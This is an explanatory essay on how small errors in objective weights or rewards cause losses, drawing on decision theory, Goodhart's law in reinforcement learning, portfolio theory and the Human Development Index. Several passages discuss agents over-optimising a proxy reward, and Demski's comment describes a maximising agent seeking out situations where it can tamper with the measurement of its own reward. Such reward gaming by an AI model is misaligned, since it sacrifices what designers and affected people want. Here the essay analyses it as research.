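So far the bounds have been in points, which mean little without a scale. A different argument bounds the share of value lost. Suppose every attribute score is zero or more, and every assumed weight is within a fraction e of the true one:

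(1 − e)wᵢ ≤ w′ᵢ ≤ (1 + e)wᵢ

Multiplying by the scores and adding up shows that the agent's valuation V′ of any option is within the same fraction of the true value V. The agent can overrate its chosen option x̂ by at most a factor of 1 + e, and underrate the best option x\* by at most a factor of 1 − e. Since it rates x̂ at least as highly as x\*,

V(x̂) ≥ V′(x̂)/(1 + e) ≥ V′(x\*)/(1 + e) ≥ [(1 − e)/(1 + e)]V(x\*)

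An agent with every weight right to within 10% therefore keeps at least 0.9/1.1 of the attainable value, or about 82%. This minimum is 98% for errors of 1%, 67% for errors of 20% and 33% for errors of 50%. These minimums hold whether the options form a smooth curve, a polygon or a short list.

No better guarantee is possible without further assumptions. Suppose an agent must choose between two goods with true weights of 0.55 and 0.45. If it underweights the first by 10% and overweights the second by 10%, it gives both a weight of 0.495 and may pick the second. It then gets 0.45 instead of 0.55, which is 82% of the best possible value. With diminishing returns, the loss is usually far smaller. In the town with square-root values, underweighting health care by 10% and overweighting green space by 10% loses only 0.2%.

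Only the ratios between weights affect a choice, so errors in the same direction partly cancel. If a and b are the smallest and largest values of w′ᵢ/wᵢ, the same proof shows that the agent keeps at least a/b. An agent whose weights are all between 40% and 60% too high keeps at least 1.4/1.6, or 87.5%.

The guarantee depends on these premises:

- No attribute score is negative. If one can be, small weight errors can cost most of the value, because a good option's total may be a small difference between large gains and large harms.
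- The agent gives some weight to everything that matters. A missing value has an error of 100%, for which the guaranteed share is zero.
- The agent scores every available option correctly on each attribute, including options unlike any it has met before.
- True value is a weighted sum of those scores, so the importance of one attribute doesn't depend on the level of another.
- The agent finds the option that is best under its assumed weights. If it reaches only a share c of the highest score available under them, the guarantee falls to c(1 − e)/(1 + e).
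- Zero is a meaningful floor. If every available option scores far above it, the agent could keep 82% and still end up with the worst of them.

### Why reinforcement learning leads to corners

In reinforcement learning, an agent collects a reward at each step that depends on its state and the action it takes. It tries to find the *policy*, a rule for choosing actions in each state, with the highest expected total reward. Designers often build the reward as a weighted sum of features. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) shows that a policy's expected total reward is then the sum of the features' expected totals, with the same weights. In one of the paper's examples, an agent makes and sells several goods at varying prices. The prices are the weights, and the quantities sold are the features.

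An agent with such a reward has a linear objective even if its designers believe in diminishing returns. A delivery robot gets the same reward for its tenth parcel as for its first, unless its state includes a count of parcels and the reward falls as the count rises.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) applies the same linearity to individual states and actions. It describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Expected total reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action, so the rewards are the weights and the frequencies are the attributes. With finitely many states and actions, the achievable frequencies form a polytope. Its corners correspond to deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state. Some deterministic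 policy is therefore always optimal, and a small change in the reward either leaves it optimal or makes another deterministic policy better.

Hidajat illustrates this with a film recommendation system. As long as documentaries remain the best choice for a viewer, her tastes can change a great deal without making the system's policy worse. If she is close to indifferent between documentaries and romantic comedies, a tiny change in her tastes can make the old policy wrong every time it recommends a film. The loss also depends on when the old policy first departs from the best one. If each wrong step loses m, a mistake at the start of a ten-step task that makes every step wrong loses 10m, while a mistake that affects only the last step loses m. Hidajat constructs pairs of tasks with T steps in which equal changes to a single reward cause losses that differ by a factor of T − 1.

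### A reward that is slightly wrong everywhere

Eric Langlois proved in *Bounding Goodhart's Law* (2018) that an agent loses at most 2ε per step by optimising a reward that is wrong by at most ε for every state and action. Under the wrong reward, the policy with the highest true reward scores at most ε per step below its true reward. The agent picks the policy with the highest score, so its choice scores at least as high as that policy, and the true reward of its choice is at most ε per step below its score.

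Langlois's bound also follows from the general inequality. The shares of time that a policy spends on each state and action add up to 1. Switching policies can therefore change these shares by at most 2 in total, and each change is multiplied by an error of at most ε.

*Dual-Frontier* (2026) shows that the factor of two is necessary. In its example, one action has a true reward of 2β and the other has a true reward of 0, but the agent believes both are worth β. If the agent picks the second action, it loses 2β, which is twice its error about either action.

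The total loss can grow with the length of the task. Over H steps without discounting, it is at most 2εH. Many agents discount later rewards, multiplying by a further factor γ at each step. In that case, according to *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2019), a reward error of ε changes any policy's value by at most ε/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.99 that is 100ε, so the loss is at most 200ε. But the available reward also grows with the length of the task, so the share lost need not grow.

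### Wrong amounts and wrong things

Langlois also showed that an agent's loss is small if the assumed reward doesn't greatly underestimate what the best policy would collect or greatly overestimate what the agent's own policy collects. Underestimating the reward in places that neither policy visits does no harm. Langlois concluded that a designer who is unsure of a reward should set it too low rather than too high. But optimisation pushes the agent towards whatever has a high assumed reward, including where that reward is an overestimate.

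Langlois wrote, "Assigning the wrong value to the right things is not too bad." He contrasted this with rewarding the wrong thing, using the example of an agent that can go to any point on a line, where the true reward is 1 at the point 1 and zero everywhere else. Suppose a designer puts the whole reward at the point 0.999 instead. The agent goes there and earns no true reward, although it is only a thousandth away from the right point. Now suppose the designer puts 0.999 of the reward at the right point and 0.001 at the neighbouring one, and adds a penalty of 10 at the point 2. The agent goes to the right point and loses nothing. The penalty is an error large enough for the 2ε bound to allow a loss of 20, but it only deters the agent from a point that has no true reward.

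In a comment on *Bounding Goodhart's Law*, the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski objected that it is unrealistic to assume the error is uniformly small. He thought it more realistic to assume that the error is small on average over some set of cases, such as the plans people might think of. The error could still be enormous in a few other cases, for example where an agent can tamper with the measurement of its own reward, and a maximising agent may well seek out those cases.

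Later theory supports Demski's concern about averages. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) studies agents that learn a reward from a fixed set of data. If the best available approximation to the reward has an error of ε on that data, the worst-case loss is at least of order √(Cε), where C is larger when the data give poorer coverage of the situations a policy visits. A very small average error can therefore still allow a large loss if the policy leads the agent to situations that were rare in the data.

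The objection has less force when the only errors are in the weights. If every feature has a score between 0 and 1 and the agent measures them all correctly, the error in the reward is never more than the sum of the absolute errors in the weights. Small errors in the weights therefore keep the error in the reward small for every option, as Langlois assumed. Demski's rare and enormous errors require another problem, such as a feature that the agent can fake or one whose score has no upper limit. If a score has no upper limit, the proportional guarantee can still hold, because it allows the error to grow with the value of the option.

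Another commenter pointed out that Langlois's bound assumes a correct model of the environment and no adversary exploiting the errors. Mistakes about the environment can accumulate faster than mistakes about reward. *Dual-Frontier* gives a bound on how far an agent can misjudge a policy. In that bound, a reward error is multiplied by the number of steps, while an error in the probabilities of what happens next is multiplied by roughly half the square of that number, times the largest possible reward. Over 100 steps, the reward error is multiplied by 100 and the probability error by 4,950 times the largest possible reward.

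### The geometry of reward error

Plain numerical distance is a misleading measure of how much two reward functions differ. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that multiplying a reward function by a tiny positive number and by the corresponding negative number gives two functions that are numerically very close but rank all policies in opposite orders. They therefore remove differences that don't affect how policies rank, then rescale both rewards to a standard size before measuring the distance. They prove that the resulting distance bounds the worst-case loss from above and below.

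Karwowski and colleagues use a distance of this kind, the angle between two rewards, but measure it only along the directions in which an agent can change how often it takes each action. When the weights flip from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, the ordinary angle between the two lists is only 2.3°. But an agent that has to spend its whole budget can change only the split between the goods, and along that line the two lists point in opposite directions, at an angle of 180°. Karwowski and colleagues also rescale returns so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1, and on that scale the flip lowers the agent's score from 1 to 0. If the agent were free to spend nothing, the worst outcome would be worth 0 instead of 0.49, the angle would be 2.3°, and the loss would be 4%.

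They use the angle to explain why training on a slightly wrong reward (a proxy) can help at first and then do harm. Training roughly follows the direction in which the proxy rises fastest. In the interior of the polytope, this also increases the true reward as long as the angle between the two rewards is less than 90°. Eventually the policy reaches the boundary and must turn to move along it. The proxy keeps rising, but the true reward may now fall. The policy turns again at each further boundary. In a small example with two states and two actions, the policy ends at one corner when the angle is small and at a different corner once the angle passes a critical value.

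To find out how common the fall is, they trained agents on grid worlds, random environments and branching trees. For each environment, they drew two random reward functions, treated one as the true reward and blended it with the other to make ten increasingly inaccurate proxies. The true reward rose and then fell during training in 19.3% of the experiments. This figure doesn't measure how often slightly wrong weights do harm, because many of the proxies were far from the true reward and a fall of any size counted. It also doesn't measure the loss at the end of training, since an agent can slip a little from its peak and still finish close to the optimum, or improve throughout and finish far below it.

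If designers can put an upper limit on the angle, they can stop training before the true reward could begin to fall. Karwowski and colleagues found that this rule prevented the fall in every experiment, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. This is because the rule stops training before any reward function within the angle could fall, even though most would have kept rising. The loss was smaller when the angle was small, but stopping early can still leave an agent with less true reward than fully optimising the wrong objective.

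## Nearly linear values and flat trade-off frontiers

Objectives range from strongly diminishing returns to strict linearity. Near the linear end, returns diminish so slowly that a small error in the weights moves nearly the whole budget, much as it would under a linear objective. The gap between how much money moves and how much value is lost is widest there.

### From logarithmic to linear

A single family of value functions, with one adjustable number r, covers the whole scale:

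V(x) = Σwᵢxᵢ^(1−r)/(1−r)

Here xᵢ is the share of a budget of 1 that goes to attribute i. The number r sets how quickly returns diminish. Raising xᵢ by 1% lowers the value of a further unit by about r%. Value is linear when r = 0. The square root in the town example is the case r = 0.5, and the function behaves like a logarithm as r approaches 1.

An extra unit spent on attribute i adds value at the rate wᵢ/xᵢ^r. As in the logarithmic case, the best shares equalise these rates, so they are proportional to wᵢ^(1/r). For the town, the shares are proportional to the squares of the weights. At r = 0.01 they are proportional to the 100th powers, so a slight difference between two weights produces a very large difference between the two budgets.

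Suppose two attributes have equal true weights, but an agent assumes weights of 0.51 and 0.49. The table gives the agent's split and the loss, again expressed as an equivalent share of the budget wasted.

| r | Split under the assumed weights | Exact loss | Square-law estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithm) | 51 : 49 | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| 0.5 (square root) | 52 : 48 | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| 0.1 | 60 : 40 | 0.20% | 0.20% |
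| 0.01 | 98 : 2 | 0.61% | 2.0% |
| 0.001 | 100 : 0 | 0.07% | 20% |

At r = 0.01, the agent treats the first attribute as worth 4% more per unit than the second and moves money to it until diminishing returns cancel the difference. But doubling the spending on an attribute lowers the value of the next unit by only 0.7%, so the agent keeps moving money until the second attribute has less than 2% of the budget. This shift loses little value because returns diminish so slowly that a dollar spent on the first attribute still does almost as much good as it would have done on the second.

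When two attributes have equal true weights, the worst an error in the weights can do is put the whole budget into one of them, which wastes 1 − 2^(−r/(1−r)) of it. That is half the budget for square roots (r = 0.5), 7.4% at r = 0.1, and only 0.7% at r = 0.01. The maximum waste rises with the number of attributes. If a thousand attributes matter equally and r is 0.01, spending everything on one of them wastes 6.7%.

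The loss from a given error can rise and then fall as values become more linear. For assumed weights of 0.51 and 0.49, it peaks at about 0.7%, when r is near 0.016 and the split is roughly 92 to 8, and then falls towards zero.

The loss from the swing is larger when the true weights are on the opposite side of the tie from the agent's. If the true weights are 0.49 and 0.51, the agent might have them reversed. At r = 0.01, the right split is then 2 to 98, but the agent chooses 98 to 2. This wastes 3.8% of the budget, close to the 4% lost through the same reversal when value is exactly linear.

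### The loss formula and where it fails

The last column of the table comes from a formula that applies to any number of attributes. Let gᵢ = ln(w′ᵢ/wᵢ) be the *log error* in weight i, which is about 0.02 for a weight that is 2% too high. Because the best shares are proportional to wᵢ^(1/r), a log error of gᵢ changes the logarithm of share i by gᵢ/r, minus whatever common amount keeps the shares adding up to 1. For small errors, the proportional change in share i is therefore

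pᵢ ≈ (gᵢ − ḡ)/r

where ḡ is the average log error, weighted by the true best shares xᵢ.

At the true optimum, an extra unit of budget adds the same value λ wherever the agent spends it, so only the curvature matters. For attribute i it is rλ/xᵢ, so changing that share by a proportion pᵢ loses about ½rλxᵢpᵢ². Adding up the losses and dividing by λ converts them from points into budget:

share of budget wasted ≈ ½rΣxᵢpᵢ² ≈ (1/2r)Σxᵢ(gᵢ − ḡ)²

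The last sum is the variance of the log errors, so the loss is that variance divided by 2r. Dividing r by ten shifts ten times as much money and raises the loss tenfold.

The formula assumes that the money moves in proportion to the error, which can't continue once one attribute has almost all of it. With the table's standard deviation of 0.02 for the log errors, the estimate is accurate at r = 0.1, more than three times too high at r = 0.01, and nearly three hundred times too high at r = 0.001.

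The formula can also underestimate the waste. In the reversed case, where the right split is 2 to 98, it predicts a waste of 0.57%, but the actual waste is 3.8%. The variance weights each error by its attribute's best share, so the error on an attribute that should get 2% of the budget barely counts, even though the agent gives that attribute nearly all the money. The proportional guarantee from the previous section has neither problem. Errors of 2% in each weight leave at least 96% of the attainable value for any r below 1.

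### Curved, flat and kinked frontiers

The same pattern appears when the options are plotted by the points they score on each attribute. The weights then form an arrow, and the best option is where the frontier runs at right angles to it. Near that option, a smooth frontier looks like an arc of a circle, whose radius R is the frontier's *radius of curvature*. R is larger when the frontier is flatter.

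If an error turns the arrow by a small angle d, in radians, the choice moves about Rd along the frontier. This moves it back by R(1 − cos d), or about Rd²/2, along the true arrow, and multiplying that distance by the true arrow's length gives the loss in points of value. If the frontier is ten times flatter, the choice moves ten times as far and the loss is ten times as large, as long as the arc is long enough.

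The town's frontier is a quarter circle of radius 10 centred at zero, so the share of value the town keeps is exactly the cosine of the angle between the true and assumed weights. Equal weights are 26.6° from the true weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and reversed weights are 53.1° from them, which is why the town loses 10.6% and 40% of the value respectively.

Huang, Lattimore and colleagues (2017), in *Following the Leader and Fast Rates in Linear Prediction*, prove a version that holds for errors of any size. If no part of the boundary is flatter than a circle of radius R, then

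loss ≤ R‖w − w′‖²/(2‖w′‖)

where the double bars denote the length of an arrow. For the town with equal weights this gives at most 0.884 points, against a true loss of 0.835.

They use the inequality to study a learner that faces new weights in every round and always picks the option that would have been best for the average of the weights so far. By round t, one more observation can shift that average only by an amount proportional to 1/t, so on a curved frontier the learner's total shortfall grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. On a polytope with random weights, the learner usually settles on one corner and the expected total shortfall stays finite, provided the average weights don't make two corners nearly tie. But if an adversary picks the weights, the total shortfall can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

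The result for curved frontiers requires the average weights to stay away from zero, because a small change to a very short weight vector can greatly change its direction. In *Curvature of Feasible Sets in Offline and Online Optimization*, Molinaro (2020) shows that the learner's shortfall stays logarithmic if no weight is negative, since the weights then can't cancel each other out.

A straight stretch of frontier has no finite R. The choice stays at one end until the arrow passes the tie, then jumps the stretch's full length, L. If the true arrow is at an angle d from the tie, the jump loses about L × d, which is first-order in d. At a kink, by contrast, many arrows lead to the same point, so an error causes no loss until it passes a threshold.

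The police ammunition that McClelland re-examined has a frontier of this kind. The three serious candidates score (0, 1), (0.28, 0.86) and (1, 0) on stopping power and on avoiding deaths, with both attributes scaled from 0 to 1. The best choice switches from the first to the second when the weight on stopping power passes 0.33, and to the third when it passes 0.54. A city that assumes a weight of 0.53 when its true weight is 0.55 picks the second bullet instead of the third and loses 1.6% of the attainable value. If it assumes 0.5 when its true weight is 0.7, it makes the same choice and loses 35%.

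A designer who dislikes sudden jumps can avoid them by giving up a little value. One way is to round off the corners of the set of options. Molinaro gives a method for replacing any convex set with a slightly smaller, curved one. For a square, one setting of the method loses at most 2% of the best value, measured from the square's centre. Ziliaskopoulos and colleagues use a related method, adding a small penalty on the squared distance from a reference option, so that the chosen option moves gradually between corners.

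### McClelland's frontiers

To see how much damage wrong weights do on frontiers of different shapes, McClelland analysed the curves

x₁ᵃ + x₂ᵃ = 1

where x₁ and x₂ are the scores on two attributes. At a = 1 the frontier is a straight line, and each point gained on one attribute costs a point on the other. At a = 2 it is a quarter circle. By a = 8 it is almost a square corner, and one option scores 0.92 on both attributes, so there is hardly a dilemma left. McClelland thought that values of a between 1 and 8 would cover most practical decisions.

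The power functions above produce these frontiers. If an agent splits a budget of 1 between two attributes and scores each as the amount spent on it raised to the power 1 − r, its frontier is McClelland's curve with a = 1/(1 − r). His three main examples, a = 1.1, 2 and 8, correspond to r of about 0.09, 0.5 and 0.875.

His formula gives the share of attainable value that an agent keeps in each case:

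| Frontier | True 0.75/0.25, assumed equal | True 0.75/0.25, assumed reversed | True equal, assumed 0.55/0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1.1 (nearly flat) | 71% | 33% | 96.9% |
| a = 2 (quarter circle) | 89% | 60% | 99.5% |
| a = 8 (nearly square) | 98% | 92% | 99.9% |

The nearly flat frontier gives the worst result in every column. In McClelland's example for a = 1.1, the true weights are 0.4 and 0.6. The best option is then close to an extreme, scoring 0.02 on the first value and 0.99 on the second. An agent with equal weights instead chooses a compromise that scores 0.53 on each and keeps 88.7% of the value.

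McClelland argued against routinely using equal weights, and compared them with the opposite shortcut, giving all the weight to the more important attribute. At a = 1.1, that shortcut always loses less than 10% of the value, and it beats equal weights unless the true weights are between 0.47 and 0.53. At a = 8, equal weights never lose more than 8.3%. On the quarter circle, neither shortcut is generally good enough, but rough estimates of the weights are. For example, if the true weight on an attribute is 0.25, any assumed weight from 0.1 to 0.4 keeps at least 95% of the value.

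Getting the order of the weights right matters most on a nearly flat frontier. Reversing 0.75 and 0.25 is a gross error, though, and the last column shows much smaller losses when the true weights are equal and the assumed ones are 10% off. A still flatter frontier, with a = 1.01, would reduce that column's loss from 3.1% to about 0.7%, because the two ends would be worth almost as much as the middle.

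### Armstrong's robot

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong discussed flat frontiers in a 2019 post, *When Goodharting is optimal*. "Goodharting" is named after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target. In AI safety, it means optimising an imperfect objective so hard that the agent sacrifices what its designers wanted.

Armstrong imagines a robot on a row of three squares. Each turn, it can stay put or move one square. Either of two reward functions might be correct. The first gives a reward of 1 for every turn on the left square, and the second gives 1 for every turn on the right square. The robot assigns the first a probability of 50.1% and the second 49.9%. To maximise its expected reward, it goes to the left square and stays there forever.

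Staying left earns about twice as much as shuttling between the two squares, although it looks like a bad case of Goodharting because a difference of 0.2 percentage points has made the right square irrelevant. Over 1,000 turns, the expected reward is about 501 for staying left, 499 for staying right, and only 250 for shuttling, because a shuttling robot spends half its time on the middle square. Armstrong argues that even someone who cares only about the right square should accept the robot's policy in advance, if she doesn't yet know which square will come out as more probable. The policy gives her an even chance of getting all 1,000 turns, while shuttling would give her 250 for certain.

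He then makes the returns diminish very slightly. Once the robot has spent n turns on a square, its next turn there gives a reward of 1/(ln n + 1) instead of 1, and the robot discounts later rewards so that an optimal policy exists. Under the optimal policy, the robot visits both squares infinitely often as long as neither probability is zero.

Armstrong's mild diminishing returns make the robot return to both squares infinitely often, but it can still spend nearly all its time on one. Ignoring discounting and the time spent moving, the robot balances the expected value of the next turn on each square. With probabilities of 50.1% and 49.9%, it would have spent about 1,032 turns on the left by the time it had spent 1,000 on the right. With 60% and 40%, it would have spent about 52,000 turns on the left, or 98% of its time. After 1,000 turns on a square, Armstrong's reward behaves like a power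 function with r at about 0.13, and r keeps falling as the turns add up.

Armstrong generalised from the robot, arguing that the effect of a small error depends on the shape of the trade-off frontier. If the frontier is rounded, a middle outcome partly satisfies every reward function, and small errors have small effects. If it is flat, the middle outcomes are only mixtures of the extremes, and a small error is likely to push the outcome to one extreme or the other. He considered a flat frontier worse, and thought it more common when goals are antagonistic, such as making people happy and minimising suffering at any cost, than when they merely compete for resources.

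### A swing in the outcome is not yet a loss

Armstrong's examples let us check how bad the flat case is. Besides the original robot, he describes one with gains from trade, where one compromise square scores 0.7 under one reward function and 0.5 under the other, and another scores the reverse. In an antagonistic version, the best squares score 1.5 under one function and −0.1 under the other. Suppose the true weights on the two functions are 0.501 and 0.499, and the robot swaps them.

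| Options | Rewards at the right choice | Rewards at the robot's choice | Loss by the true weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains from trade | 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.7 | 0.0004 (0.07%) |
| Mutually exclusive | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 0.0020 (0.4%) |
| Antagonistic | 1.5 and −0.1 | −0.1 and 1.5 | 0.0032 (0.5%) |

The cases rank as Armstrong predicted, with the antagonistic goals doing worst. But in the last two rows the loss is half a percent or less, even though the outcome reverses completely. Armstrong's remark about small errors is therefore right about the outcome but mostly wrong about value, as measured by the true weights. By the general inequality, a tiny error can do serious harm only if the frontier allows an enormous change in the outcome.

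The same distinction applies to *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a paper about training language models, which proves that an arbitrarily small change in reward can make the optimal policy jump. The proof starts with two actions that are exactly tied and adds a tiny bonus to the second. A model that had been choosing the first action must then switch entirely, and one that had been choosing randomly between them must always choose the second. This is a concern for anyone who needs the model's behaviour to be predictable, but the switch loses nothing by the original reward, under which the two actions were equally good.

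Flat frontiers are more dangerous when the weights are probabilities, as they are for Armstrong's robot, and only one reward function is correct. If that turns out to be the one for the right-hand square, a robot that stayed on the left-hand square gets no reward. When an agent's attributes both matter, and almost equally, neither can turn out to be worthless, so its case is closer to the one in the table above.

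The other danger is that the frontier may look flat only to the agent. The earlier agent, which assumes weights of 0.51 and 0.49 and believes r is 0.01, spends 98% of its budget on one of two equally important attributes. If it is right about r, it wastes 0.6% of the budget. If true value follows a square root, the same split wastes 37%, and if it follows a logarithm, 73%. Hardly any of the waste in these last two cases comes from the weights, since an agent with the same weights and the right value function would waste 0.04% or less.

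This second danger is close to Armstrong's own diagnosis. He wrote that people fear Goodharting because their real preferences aren't linear: a universe with twice as much friendship and no fun is not as good as one with both. If two small changes to the world cancel out in value, he expected that making each a million times larger would usually leave the world much worse. He concluded that Goodhart effects need not cause undue fear under four conditions:

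- The agent optimises a probability-weighted mixture of the candidate reward functions, and not just the most likely one.
- The ideal reward function is among the candidates, and the learning process doesn't penalise it, for example for being complicated.
- The agent puts the candidates on comparable scales.
- If the ideal reward has diminishing returns, the learning process takes them into account explicitly.

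Armstrong thought the second condition was the hardest to meet. A commenter was more worried about the last, because the exact rate at which returns diminish may be hard to infer, and a wrong rate could cause a milder version of the same problem. The commenter added that averaging over several possible rates might not help, because the candidates whose returns diminish most slowly would dominate the average. Armstrong proposed rescaling the candidates to prevent this.

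### Portfolios that reshuffle

Investors often face nearly flat frontiers because many assets are close substitutes. The standard way to choose a portfolio is to trade expected return against variance, a measure of risk. Each asset's expected return acts like a weight on the amount held, and investors estimate these returns with considerable error.

Best and Grauer (1991), in *On the Sensitivity of Mean-Variance-Efficient Portfolios to Changes in Asset Means*, examined how a portfolio responds to a change in one asset's expected return. When the investor could not bet against assets by selling them short, a surprisingly small increase in one asset's expected return removed half the securities from the portfolio but left the portfolio's expected return and risk virtually unchanged. When the budget was the only constraint, so that short selling was allowed, the portfolio's return and variance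 could also be extremely sensitive to such a change.

A small example shows why the constraint matters so much. Suppose two funds have the same true expected return, each has a volatility of 20% a year, and their correlation is 0.99. An investor who maximises expected return minus variance should hold half of each, but overestimates the first fund's return by one percentage point. If short selling isn't allowed, the investor puts everything into the first fund. This moves half the portfolio but raises volatility only from 19.9% to 20%, a loss equivalent to 0.02 percentage points of return a year.

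With short selling, the same investor puts 675% of the money into the first fund and bets 575% against the second. Volatility rises to about 27%, and the loss is equivalent to 3.1 points of return a year, roughly 150 times the loss without short selling. The error and the curvature are the same in both cases, but without short selling, the investor has moved all the money into the first fund long before the small difference between the funds can cancel the error.

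A portfolio's Sharpe ratio is its expected return above the risk-free rate divided by its volatility. In *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)*, Noguer i Alonso (2026) proves that this ratio equals the best attainable ratio times the cosine of the angle between the chosen portfolio and the best one, in a geometry that accounts for how the assets move together. If a portfolio is exactly optimal for one set of expected returns, a small change in those returns therefore lowers its Sharpe ratio, relative to the best attainable, by only a second-order amount. Noguer i Alonso concludes that simple rules such as equal holdings are never optimal but rarely lose much.

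How much this should reassure investors depends on whether their errors are small. In 2006 Mark Kritzman argued that fears about estimation error were hype, using an example with eight countries' stock indices whose expected returns were nearly identical. In a comment on Kritzman's paper, Michaud (2019) simulated investors who had to estimate their inputs from 60 months of returns. At the middle of three risk-aversion settings, the best possible portfolio had a utility of 3.3, equal holdings had 3.0, and portfolios optimised on the estimates averaged 1.3. Michaud runs a portfolio optimisation firm, and one of the remedies he suggested was his own refinement of the method.

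His result is compatible with Best and Grauer's because it involved much larger errors. If an asset's volatility is 20% a year, five years of data leave a standard error of about nine percentage points in its average annual return, far more than the differences in return between nearly identical assets. Michaud's investors also had to estimate the risks, so they made errors in every input at once, whereas Best and Grauer changed only one expected return.

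## When a small error costs most of the value

Under the proportional guarantee, an agent whose weights are all within 10% of the correct ones achieves at least 82% of the attainable value. If one of the guarantee's premises fails, an agent with equally small errors can achieve none of that value or do harm.

### Adding where value multiplies

Suppose an agent divides a budget of 1 between two goods that are useless without each other, such as a clinic's staff and its medicines. The true value is √(x₁x₂), where x₁ is the amount spent on staff and x₂ is the amount spent on medicines. The best split is half and half, which is worth 0.5. If the agent instead maximises 0.51x₁ + 0.49x₂, it spends the whole budget on staff, and the true value is zero.

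The weights decide only which good the agent spends its whole budget on. If they were 0.49 and 0.51, it would buy only medicines, which is also worth zero. If they were exactly equal, every split would score the same, and the agent might choose any of them. If the agent instead used its weights of 0.51 and 0.49 as exponents, maximising x₁^0.51 × x₂^0.49, it would split the budget 51 to 49 and lose only 0.02% of the attainable value. The large loss comes from the linear form, because true value isn't a weighted sum of the scores the agent uses.

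A designer could easily miss this mistake.

| Split (staff : medicines) | Agent's score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 50 : 50 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 60 : 40 | 0.502 | 0.490 |
| 75 : 25 | 0.505 | 0.433 |
| 90 : 10 | 0.508 | 0.300 |
| 100 : 0 | 0.510 | 0 |

For the fairly even splits a clinic would normally consider, the agent's score is within 3% of the true value. The score is far off only for extreme splits, which are the ones an agent with a linear objective chooses.

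Even a crude correction to the shape helps a great deal. Stewart (1993) simulated methods for choosing among options based on a decision-maker's judgments, and concluded that analysts need to model the nonlinearity in value. The simulations used a piecewise linear function, made of straight segments with different slopes. If the clinic's agent keeps its weights but counts each good at half the rate once spending on it passes 0.5, it splits the budget evenly. If the designer puts the change of slope too late, at 0.7, the agent splits the budget 70 to 30 and still achieves 92% of the attainable value.

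Developers face the same choice when they train a language model to be helpful and harmless, with a separate reward for each property. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) proposes transforming the rewards before adding them, so that an answer must be good on every property to get a high total. The transformation subtracts a reference score from each reward, converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1 that acts as the probability that the answer is good, and takes the logarithm of that number.

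Suppose one answer is 6 points above the reference for helpfulness and 4 points below it for harmlessness, while another is 0.8 above it on both. Adding the scores gives 2 and 1.6, so the more harmful answer wins. Adding the logarithms of the probabilities instead is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which gives 0.018 and 0.476, so the second answer wins.

### The Human Development Index

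The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) had to choose a shape of this kind for its Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income into one score for each country. UNDP first converts each dimension into an index between 0 and 1. It used to take the arithmetic mean of the three, so a gain on one index always made up for an equal loss on another. In 2010 it switched to the geometric mean, the cube root of their product. A country with indices of 1, 1 and 0 would have scored 0.67 under the old formula but scores zero under the new one. According to the *Human Development Report 2010*, the change ended perfect substitutability between the dimensions and captured how well rounded a country's performance was.

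For most countries, the geometric and arithmetic means give similar scores. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) uses Benin as a worked example, with indices of 0.628 for health, 0.396 for education and 0.550 for income. Their geometric mean is 0.515, and their arithmetic mean would be 0.525.

The switch to a geometric mean had a much larger effect on the trade-offs between dimensions, although their weights stayed equal. In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion (2011) calculated how much extra income per person would keep a country's score the same if life expectancy fell by one year. The amount was about $9,000 a year in the richest countries and $0.51 in Zimbabwe. A geometric mean is most sensitive to whichever index is closest to zero. Zimbabwe was the poorest country, so a tiny gain in income raised its score as much as an extra year of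 life did. The switch lowered the implied value of longevity in all but eight of the 169 countries.

In *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*, Rodríguez, the head of research at the office that produces the index, defended the new formula. He argued that if an HIV epidemic damages a country's health, the country should put more emphasis on health than before, which the old formula ruled out. He added that the index measures people's capabilities, not their welfare. In *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, Ravallion (2010) agreed that perfect substitution had been dubious, but argued that another formula could have relaxed it with less objectionable trade-offs. Rodríguez had already objected that this proposal dropped the index's special treatment of income without an ethical justification.

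Ravallion's figures show the danger of using such an index as an objective. The geometric mean prevents a country from offsetting a collapse in one dimension with gains in the others. But a planner who maximised the index for Zimbabwe would have given up a year of everyone's life for 52 cents of annual income per person.

Within the education index, UNDP still uses the arithmetic mean, rather than the geometric mean, of the schooling adults have had and the schooling children can expect. UNDP considers perfect substitution between the two reasonable because many developing countries have adults with little schooling but are eager to get all their children into school.

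### Goods that nearly cancel bads

The proportional guarantee also assumes that no attribute lowers an option's value. Suppose an agent must choose one of three projects, each of which produces some units of a good and some of a bad. Each unit of the good adds 1 point, and each unit of the bad subtracts 1 point.

| Project (good, bad) | True net value | Net value with the bad underweighted by 5% | Net value with the bad overweighted by 5% |
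|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 98 | 2 | 6.9 | −2.9 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 300, 305 | −5 | 10.25 | −20.25 |

The first project is the best, but an agent that underweights harm by 5% picks the third, which does more harm than good. An error of 3.4% would have been enough to lead to that choice.

A 5% error in the weight changes the first project's harm of 98 by 4.9 points, which is almost two and a half times the project's net value of 2. In general, the proportional error in net value is the proportional error in the weight multiplied by the ratio of harm to net value. For the first project that ratio is 49, so even a 1% error in the weight changes the net value by about half.

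The proof of the guarantee still works if it accounts for this magnification. Suppose the good and bad in every option add up to at most K times the size of its net value. If every weight is right to within a fraction e, and Ke is less than 1, the agent keeps at least (1 − Ke)/(1 + Ke) of the best attainable value. In the table K is 121, because the third project has 605 units of good and bad for a net value of −5, so the guarantee disappears once the errors reach about 0.8%. The investor who bet heavily against one fund to buy more of a nearly identical one was in a similar position.

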